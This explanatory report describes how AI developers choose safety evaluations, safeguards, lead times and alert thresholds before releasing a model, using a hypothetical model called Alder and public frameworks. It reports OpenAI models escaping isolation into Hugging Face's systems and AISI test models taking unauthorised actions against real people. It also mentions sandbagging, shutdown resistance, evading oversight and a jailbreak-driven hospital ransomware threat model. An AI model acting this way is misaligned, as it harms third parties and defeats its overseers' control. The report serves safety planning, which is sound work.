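# Choosing AI safety evaluations and safeguards before a model is released

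## What is settled before an AI model is released, and who settles it?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and add protections that make those abilities harder for customers to misuse. This work takes time, because specialists have to write realistic tests of skills such as hacking, and engineers have to build monitoring systems and check whether they catch people misusing the model. A developer therefore chooses many of its tests and protections while the model is still in training, or earlier, before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do.

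An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a safety decision. A *safeguard* (many documents say "mitigation") is a protection against harm from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how customers use it, restricting who gets access, or guarding it against theft. *Safety measure* covers both evaluations and safeguards. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer publishes the dangers it tests for and the safeguards each level of danger requires.

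Safety frameworks date from 2023. The concept came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes the basic approach, in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular protections at each one, and is prepared to pause if those protections aren't in place. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve commit to some protection at release. Nine say they will hold back a release if a model has dangerous abilities before the protections are ready, and eight set conditions for halting development. Some of these commitments are now law or close to it. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must define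 at least one level of risk that their model has not reached, so they have to consider future models too.

### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a company wants to build a model, called Alder, that writes software well. Such a model will probably also be good at finding security flaws in software.

During planning, the company's security staff write down how someone might do harm with Alder. In their scenario, a gang of ordinary skill opens an account and uses prompts that get around Alder's refusals. The gang has Alder search hospital software for a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a "zero-day"), gets working attack code, and locks the records of several hundred hospitals for ransom. A *threat model* is a step-by-step description, like this one, of who or what could cause harm with a model and how.

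The company sets a *capability threshold*, which is how capable Alder would have to be for the story to become plausible. At that level, the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two such thresholds for hacking in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools attached, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse ready before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September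 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put a model at the Critical level for the first time.

The threat model determines what the staff build next, even though only documents exist at this point. They have imagined a gang with an account, so they commission a test of Alder's ability to find flaws and a system that monitors accounts. If the real danger turns out to be an employee who copies the model, or Alder itself attacking an outside computer during a task, the company may have built nothing that would catch it.

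Training brings the first choice that the company can't take back. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers five current practices: filtering the training data, post-training (later training that shapes behaviour, including refusals), monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Filtering has to come first. If Alder has already been trained on thousands of write-ups of attack code, the company can train it not to discuss them, but the only sure way to remove the knowledge is to train again without them. Filtering also removes material that a hospital's security team might want to ask about.

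Where training happens also matters. Modern models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score rewards the better attempts. For a model like Alder, many of those tasks involve running code, so it can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during an internal hacking test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

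A company that wants to contain Alder in training therefore needs the containment in place before the run begins. Adding it later is possible but expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that raising the security of its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that work on Astra would stay paused until OpenAI had moved it to the stricter set-up. The review has also been gradually moving earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement-learning run at the frontier. Ideally these would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and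 concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Alder's evaluators then run the evaluations themselves. They can't test Alder on a working hospital, so they build a copy of a hospital network, plant flaws in it, and count how many Alder finds and exploits. This count is a proxy, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers rely on proxies because nobody can put a model in every situation it will meet. How well the proxies carry over to unfamiliar situations is an open question. In one OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better still tended to behave better in real use, so the test retained some value for comparing models. Tests also become outdated, because a mock hospital that looked real to one generation of models may look obviously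 fake to the next.

OpenAI divides its ability tests into two kinds. Automated tests run on every model the framework covers, and each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and involve outside experts, laboratory studies or *red-teaming*, in which people try to make the model misbehave or get round its protections. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, but they still treat the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of it. If Alder breaks into 60 of 100 mock systems, the company should assume that a determined attacker could get it to break into at least 60.

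The warning score and any harm caused by the test itself are hard to undo at this stage. If the company changes the score after seeing Alder's results, outsiders will wonder, with some reason, whether it did so to suit the release. Testing can also affect people outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 hacking tests with several models after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. In ten of those tests, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Diario TI reported in *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*. A sealed-off test would have prevented those actions, but it might also have hidden what the models could do.

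If Alder crosses the threshold, its developer has to show that the safeguards work. OpenAI's procedure is to list the plausible ways the harm could happen in the planned release, pick safeguards for each, and then decide how to measure each safeguard and what standard it must meet. Against the hospital gang, Alder's developer might rely on refusals that hold up under pressure, monitoring that catches the gang before it does much damage, and identity checks that keep it from getting an account.

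None of these will be perfect. The risk that remains once they are in place is the *residual risk*. Take 1,000 serious attempts at misuse, refusals that stop 90% of them, and monitoring that catches 80% of the rest in time:

1,000 × (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 20 attempts that get through.

The multiplication assumes that the second safeguard works as well against attackers who have beaten the first as it does against everyone else. That is doubtful, because a disguised request that gets past the refusals may get past the monitor too. If the monitor caught only 30% of the attempts that got past the refusals, 70 would get through. Someone at the company also has to judge whether 20 is acceptable, because no test can determine that.

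Earlier promises also limit the choice. If Alder's developer has promised its large customers that it won't keep their conversations, it can't easily add a monitor that depends on keeping them.

At the review, the people responsible look at the evidence about the model's abilities and safeguards together. Besides test scores, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert consultations, experience with other released models and investigations of serious incidents. (OpenAI (2026) published this second rulebook in May to show how its practices fit the new Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.) The reviewers can recommend release or ask for more testing, different safeguards or a narrower release. They can ask for a different training set only if the company is willing to start training over.

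How reversible a release is depends on its form. If customers reach Alder through the company's own servers, the company can later tighten monitoring, close accounts, or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and remove the refusals, and the company can do little to stop them. OpenAI cites publishing an existing model's weights as an example of a change that can warrant a new assessment.

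### The people who decide

Most of these decisions go through a *standing body*, a permanent group that reviews safety measures for one model after another. The several kinds of standing body differ a good deal in how closely they are involved with any particular model.

- **Company review groups** consist of senior staff from different departments. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, while the company's leadership makes the final decision.
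- **Board committees** are made up of directors who oversee what management decides. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee for this.
- **Government testing institutes**, such as the UK's, run their own evaluations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can test models before release.
- **Standards committees** bring together engineers, officials and company representatives to write methods for a whole industry, so they rarely rule on one model. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asks for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents.
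- **Expert panels** supply knowledge that a developer lacks, for instance of biology or hospital security. Their members may know little about AI, and usually they advise without deciding.

Outside assessors don't fit neatly into any of these. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four, including METR, that let them see things such as unfinished versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, as Kumari noted the same month in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

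### Too little protection, or too much

A *mismatch* is a difference between the measures a developer chose and the ones it needed. One kind is *under-protection*, in which a needed measure is missing. For example, Alder is released with good refusals but no working monitor, and the gang finds a phrasing that gets past the refusals. The missing measure can also be an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

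*Over-protection* means that a burdensome safeguard turns out to have been unnecessary. For example, Alder may be poor at finding flaws in real hospital software, but the company has spent months on a monitor and trained the model to refuse almost any question about security. The hospital's own staff then can't use it to look for flaws. OpenAI stresses that the same abilities help both defenders and attackers, and that defenders may have only a brief period when AI gives them an advantage. OpenAI has an interest in that argument because it sells these models, but the point about defenders still seems right.

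A single release can be both over-protected and under-protected, for example when the developer heavily restricts customers but has nothing to stop a dishonest employee. Under-protection tends to show up as an incident, although sometimes a developer is lucky and avoids one. Over-protection is harder to spot, because a year without attacks looks the same whether the monitor deterred attackers or there were none.

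More information would help with both, and Alder's developer gets more as training proceeds. At the planning stage it has only the previous model and a forecast. Halfway through training it can test a partly trained copy, and at the end it can test the finished model. Waiting improves the estimate but leaves less time to build safeguards, and the time each one needs varies widely. OpenAI's approach is to start on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. This helps, but judging what is likely still requires a forecast. A company that orders the account monitor during planning may pay for something Alder doesn't need, though it may be able to use it on the next model. If it waits for the final scores, it will know whether it needs the monitor, but if it does, it will have to delay the release, restrict it, or go ahead without one.

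## How far ahead must each safety measure be chosen?

How long the company behind Alder can afford to wait before it orders its account monitor depends on the monitor's *lead time*, the time between choosing a safety measure and having it ready and tested. Lead time consists of building, testing and review, which gives a simple rule:

latest decision date = release date − (building time + testing time + review time)

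In an invented example, a company plans to release a model called Alder on 28 June 2027 and wants a misuse classifier, a smaller model that reads customers' requests and flags the dangerous ones. Its engineers need 8 weeks to build the classifier, its red team needs 3 weeks to attack it, and the reviewers need 1 week to assess the results. The work takes 12 weeks in total, so the company has to choose the classifier by 5 April. Building ends on 31 May and the attacks end on 21 June.

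The red team's job is to find holes, but this schedule leaves no time to repair them. Suppose each round of attacks has a 50% chance of finding a hole, and each hole takes two weeks to repair and requires another three weeks of attacks. The company then has a 50% chance of finishing in 12 weeks, a 75% chance of finishing within 17, and an 87.5% chance of finishing within 22. To be 75% sure of releasing in June, it has to choose by 1 March, and to be 87.5% sure, by 25 January.

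Some measures are needed before release, so their deadlines have to be counted back from the date they are needed. If Alder's reinforcement learning starts on 1 February 2027 and its sealed-off training environment also takes 12 weeks to set up, the company has to choose the environment by 9 November 2026, more than seven months before any customer sees the model.

### The pace of new models

Most models that become the best in the world hold that place for less than twelve weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 tests into one index of ability. As of mid-2026, 17 models had taken the top place on this index since February 2024, and their median stay was about seven weeks. Only three lasted twelve weeks or more, and all three reached the top in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, which led before these 17 models, had held the top place for 352 days.

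In this count, any increase in the top score, however small, is a change of leader. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.29, a gap many times smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI thinks several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically clear changes. Seven weeks is therefore a rough figure, but it would have to be much too low for a 12-week classifier to count as quick.

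A developer's own release dates matter more for its planning than who is in first place. According to the dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with gaps of 14, 4, 8, 4 and 7 weeks between releases. Anthropic released its Claude Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 about 10, 10 and 6 weeks apart. If OpenAI had needed a new classifier that took 12 weeks to prepare for GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April 2026, it would have had to choose it by 29 January. OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4 by then, so it would have been planning three releases ahead without having seen how customers used either model.

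Rivals' releases still affect the choice somewhat. When OpenAI's review group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains less from OpenAI's. That baseline may change within three months of choosing a safeguard. Developers can gain some time with a *safety buffer*, which means starting work on a safeguard when a model's test score is still below the level that requires it.

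### From days to years

Automated tests are the quickest measures to run. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the European code of practice, has a developer run light tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles. The developer also runs them after each phase of post-training, and before giving more teams access to the model or giving the model new tools. A developer could keep to that schedule only if each round of tests took days at most.

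Writing a new automated test takes longer, and sometimes a developer can't finish one early. When OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The new test is labelled June to August 2026, and OpenAI published results on 1 September, so the last stage of building and running it took about a month at most. OpenAI couldn't have assembled those 20 questions in the spring, because nobody had disclosed the flaws yet, but it could have prepared the software that runs and scores the test well before then.

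Tests that depend on human experts take weeks or more. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, outside testers given three weeks or less usually have no time to design a new evaluation, adapt an old one, build the supporting software or repeat a failed test. A new expert test therefore probably needs more than three weeks, even with the staff already in place. Laboratory studies in biology take even longer, because researchers have to recruit participants and wait for the experiments to run.

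OpenAI's response to a 2026 security incident is an example for isolated research environments. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published four weeks later, reports that immediately after the incident the company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, safer way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

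The new rules required stronger isolation wherever the computers run code written by a model. They also required network controls so that one break-in wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing access rights. On 18 August a significant number of Astra's workloads had still not moved to the new set-up. The company restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, 38 days after the disclosure, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

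The figure of five and a half weeks comes from one company, OpenAI, which was rebuilding existing systems in an emergency with part of its research stopped. A company doing the same while operating normally would probably need longer. A company designing its environment from scratch might avoid some of the work, because much of OpenAI's effort went into moving existing workloads over.

Protections against misuse take months to mature. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for hacking in February 2026, and it says it has strengthened the safeguards with every launch since. It added classifiers that read the model's internal activity for signs of misuse for GPT-5.6, and worked more on the model's own refusals for Astra. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

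The present set of protections took seven months to develop, though a single classifier takes much less time. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities, and announced on 1 September that the safeguards were good enough for release. Those 25 days are less than half of the 8 weeks that Alder's engineers would need just to build their classifier, and OpenAI could hardly have met that schedule without the earlier work.

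A developer also has to plan for the hardware that monitoring needs. OpenAI estimates that its new internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. A company that has already promised all its chips to training and customers will have to take capacity for monitoring from one of them.

A developer that runs short of time can release a model to different groups at different times. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra by some weeks and would at first give full access to the model's hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The safeguards for the general public then have a later deadline, and the developer can watch how the model behaves with the first group before it widens access.

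Protecting a model's weights from theft requires the longest lead time. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of this protection by how capable an attacker each would stop. Under METR's template, a developer should reach the third level, which should stop most malicious attackers, before creating a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own at a cost comparable to hiring human experts. The template's test for this ability is whether the model succeeds half of the time on hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours.

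The deadline is early because a developer can't recall stolen weights any more than published ones. A company that starts on security only after its evaluations show that Alder has reached this level has missed the deadline. Some improvements are quick. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened weight protection, encryption, and restrictions on network and tool access for Astra. The top security levels have to hold against well-funded states, so a company may have to vet its staff again and rebuild parts of its data centres. That would probably take years, although METR's template gives only the order of these steps, not their durations.

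### How long outside testers get

Outside testers need a model that is close to finished, so they work at the end of the schedule, when a delay is most visible. In 2025 they often had very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had a week. Journalists reported the same year that OpenAI had shortened its own testing.

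In about a week, testers can try basic prompts and public tests and find the obvious weaknesses. With a month, they can write tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break, and repeat the rest often enough to trust the results. But a longer window requires the developer to assign staff to support the testers, and it may delay the release. The model may also change so much in the meantime that customers get something different from what the testers examined.

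More access can make up for some of the missing time. Suppose Alder gives a dangerous answer to a question 1% of the time. Testers who can only ask the question and read the reply need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the answer is short and the developer lets them see the probability that the model assigns to each possible reply, they can see the 1% almost immediately. But this only works if they think of the question. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of access can't really replace one another, and that testers with a short window often can't use extra information about the model.

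In 2026, the time government testers had before a model's release depended heavily on the developer. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In the same few weeks, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Ticong (2026) summarised their account in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first Anthropic model released without AISI taking part in pre-release testing.

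Anthropic could do this because the British arrangement is voluntary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator with the power to compel access, as MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported in July. Outsiders also struggle to check how long AISI gets. When an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access, the minister replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

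In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers also supply versions with weaker guardrails. The agreements allow for evaluation before release and further assessment afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing after release can find problems that everyone missed, but too late to affect the decision to release. A developer that wants CAISI's results before it decides has to allow time for them in its schedule.

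### What the law requires before release

Europe comes closest to setting a specific lead time for choosing safety measures. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code must submit a safety report on the model before release and keep the report up to date.

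Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out two exceptions: the company has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a quarter of that time.

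Suppose the company gives outside testers four weeks with Alder and keeps the final week for its own review and the report. It then has to hand over Alder by 24 May 2027, a week before the classifier is due. During that first week, the testers can measure Alder's capabilities but have no finished classifier to attack. If the company wants them to have the full four weeks with the classifier too, the testing stage grows from three weeks to four, which increases the lead time from 12 weeks to 13 and moves the latest decision date from 5 April to 29 March.

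The European duties also start long before release. Under METR's template, the developer begins assessing risks when it starts pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and finishes a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. It repeats that assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a better model will replace the current one in less than a month. Under the template, the developer also estimates when its models will reach higher levels of risk.

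California's SB 53 sets no minimum testing time, but it requires a large developer to publish a report, in addition to its framework, by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

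An accurate report has to describe evaluations that the company has run and safeguards that it has built. These have the same lead times as before, even though the company can upload the report in an afternoon. If Alder's maker starts its classifier in June, it can still meet the publication deadline, but it would have to report that the classifier isn't ready.

### Building once for many releases

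If Alder's maker releases a model every seven weeks and builds a new 12-week classifier for each, it will have about 1.7 classifiers in progress on average (12 ÷ 7), all needing engineers and a red team. If it keeps one classifier and repeats only the three weeks of attacks and the week of review, each release needs four weeks of work, which fits between releases.

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that advances in reasoning models had let it add new abilities with less extra training, so it could release better models more often. It concluded that it needed automated tests that could keep up, with periodic in-depth assessments to check them. OpenAI also expected to reuse many safeguards, and thought most releases might need few new ones. The framework applies to a new release only if the model might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't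 address. A smaller model derived from one that stayed below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

Reusing earlier work saves OpenAI money, and a company in a hurry could use it as an excuse to skip work. Reuse still makes sense, because without it a company releasing every few weeks would need several teams or would have to leave safeguards out. Charnock and colleagues suggest something similar for outside testing. They think light access might be enough for a minor update, and would reserve deeper access for models whose abilities have increased sharply.

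Reusing safeguards saves most of the development time between models of similar ability, but Astra suggests that when a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to build new safeguards and so needs to anticipate the jump. OpenAI had six months of experience with hacking safeguards to build on, yet it still delayed Astra's release by weeks. This was partly because Astra had moved from High to Critical and needed protection against the model's own unauthorised actions as well as misuse by customers.

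Even then, part of the testing carries over. OpenAI reran every jailbreak from its earlier testing periods against Astra's safeguards to check that old vulnerabilities were still fixed, and used its newest automated attackers to look for new ones. The company can prepare the reruns before a model exists, but it needs a model to attack before it can search for new vulnerabilities, so Alder's maker should keep its red team free for the last weeks before release.

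## How are measures chosen for threats that nobody has seen yet?

Alder's security staff invented the hospital gang in the company's threat model, and they could quickly invent fifty more threats. The company can't build a test and a safeguard for each one, and it has no record of past attacks to show which are likely. OpenAI described one way of choosing in its April 2025 framework. It wrote that experience with earlier models helps with familiar risks, but that a new kind of danger may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

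### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

OpenAI starts from a definition of severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then checks whether the risk from a particular ability meets five criteria, which it drew partly from Meta's framework:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the model to severe harm.
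2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: a plausible threat model in this area ends in harm on the scale above.
4. *Net new*: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that attacker's skills.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

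The hospital attack probably meets all five criteria. Its steps are plausible, and the mock hospital network gives the company something to measure. A long shutdown of several hundred hospitals could kill or badly injure thousands of patients, and the harm begins as soon as the records lock. The threat is also new because a gang with ordinary skills would have struggled to find its own zero-days in 2021.

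When a danger meets the criteria, OpenAI makes it a "Tracked Category". OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, tests each covered model against them, and prepares safeguards. The three categories in the 2025 framework are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI keeps a separate list of "Research Categories" for dangers that don't yet qualify, either because it can't yet measure them rigorously or because they are abilities that do no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against another danger. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, since much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. The other four entries concern the model's own conduct: carrying out long tasks without direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining its safeguards, and *sandbagging*, which means performing differently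 on a test than in real use.

For the dangers on its research list, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries where feasible. It doesn't set High and Critical thresholds for these dangers, so a worrying discovery doesn't automatically delay a release. The framework gives only potential responses. For example, if a model is rated High in a tracked category and can also carry out a long attack unaided, OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against the model itself.

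For tracked dangers, OpenAI uses both automated tests with preset warning scores and slower deep dives. Its biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. If the automated results stay below the warning scores, reviewers can either conclude without a deep dive that the model hasn't reached the threshold, or ask for one if they want more evidence. The automated tests give no warning of dangers they don't cover, so people have to think of those themselves.

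### Persuasion, and what else the criteria leave out

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion. A model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. The 2025 version removed persuasion from the tracked dangers and didn't add it to the research list. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. It said it would handle the risk by other means, including banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

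OpenAI didn't say exactly which criterion persuasion fails. Suppose a chatbot spends two years persuading millions of parents not to vaccinate their children. Thousands of children might die, which would be a severe harm, but the deaths would come gradually, and health authorities would have time to notice and respond. The harm would therefore be neither instantaneous nor clearly irremediable.

This was also the only technical explanation that the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find. The essay accepts the rule's purpose, since preventing a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts. But people may not want to undo persuasion once it has worked on them, and a sufficiently persuasive model might even convince them that it wasn't persuasive. On this view, a developer has to measure a model's ability to persuade long before it becomes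 dangerous.

Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion. The critic was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception by models, but much less about changes in people's political views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

The case for requiring special safeguards against persuasion looks weak while ordinary responses still work, but there is a stronger case for measuring it. Without measurements, OpenAI may not notice when those responses stop working. It could have used its research list to keep measuring persuasion.

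Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in important situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that such harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Google treats this as a reason to avoid very costly security, but it keeps the threshold, which it calls exploratory.

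In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the rulebook it wrote for the new laws. The rulebook sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release may be better than testing beforehand, so manipulation is listed again but has no threshold that could stop a release.

The criteria also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", and thezvi objected to its removal because OpenAI would now wait for a danger to become known before revising the framework. The critic who agreed about persuasion also welcomed this change, arguing that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. It is hard to write a test for a danger that nobody has described, but general precautions, such as isolating a model during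 training, don't need such a precise description.

### Alert thresholds and tracked levels

Once a developer has chosen a danger and set a capability threshold, it needs warning before a model reaches it. Google's framework, which its AI laboratory Google DeepMind uses, has capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". Google runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each one. It also sets an *alert threshold* slightly below the capability threshold, and the gap between them is the safety buffer.

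The alert is supposed to go off if a model might reach the capability threshold before Google's next full assessment. Google then estimates how close the model is to the threshold, consults experts and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. If progress speeds up, it can test more often or move the alert. It can also move the alert if a model sets it off but turns out to be far from the threshold and poses an acceptable risk. That makes sense if the alert was badly placed, but a company under pressure to release a model might be tempted to reach that conclusion too easily.

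In April 2026 Google added *tracked capability levels*, thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They differ from alerts because a model at a tracked level may already be dangerous. For example, a model reaches the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack that does significant harm.

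The other new level is for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including from sensitive uses inside the company. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

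Tracked levels give Google a reason to build some protections while the likely harm is still limited. Google also requires a safety case for severe harm, but not for a model at a tracked level.

### How large a buffer does a developer need?

Google gives no figures for its buffer, but anyone can work one out from the lead time and the rate of progress. Suppose Alder's maker measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time, counted in an expert's working hours. Its capability threshold is eight hours, as in METR's template. Task length doubles every four months, and the safeguards take six months to build and test. During those six months, ability grows by a factor of:

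2^(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

The company therefore has to start when the model reaches 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 35%, of the threshold. For Alder, this is a task length of 2 hours 50 minutes. If ability instead doubles every 89 days, it grows about 4.1-fold in the same period, so the alert belongs at about 24% of the threshold, or 1 hour 56 minutes.

These figures apply only if the company notices immediately when a model passes the alert. If it tests every two months, the model might pass the alert the day after a test, so the buffer needs to cover eight months of growth. That puts the alert at 25% of the threshold with the slower doubling and 15% with the faster one.

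Measurement error lowers the alert threshold further. If the model's real ability could be up to 1.5 times the measured figure, a model measured at two hours might manage three. To be safe, the company also has to divide the threshold by 1.5.

| What the buffer covers | Alert if ability doubles every 4 months | Alert if ability doubles every 89 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six months to build safeguards | 35% (2 h 50 min) | 24% (1 h 56 min) |
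| The same, with tests every two months | 25% (2 h) | 15% (1 h 12 min) |
| The same, with a possible error of 1.5 times | 17% (1 h 20 min) | 10% (48 min) |

An alert at 10% is very early. If the measurement is accurate and ability doubles every four months, the model needs about another 13 months to reach the threshold, so the company could finish its safeguards seven months before it needs them. An alert at 90% gives far too little time, because at the same rate the model would reach the threshold in less than three weeks.

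Google describes its alerts as "marginally" earlier than the capability thresholds. This can work if Google tests often and already has most of the safeguards, because the buffer between the two only has to last until the next assessment. A developer that still needs six months to build its safeguards needs a much larger buffer.

The calculation also needs a scale on which twice the score means twice the ability. Scores on a hacking exam may not work this way, and a model that scores 100% may be far better than the exam can show. Progress is also uneven. If a new model is three times as capable as the last one the company tested, it can be above the capability threshold even though the last one was below a 35% alert.

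### Why a good test can still give too low a result

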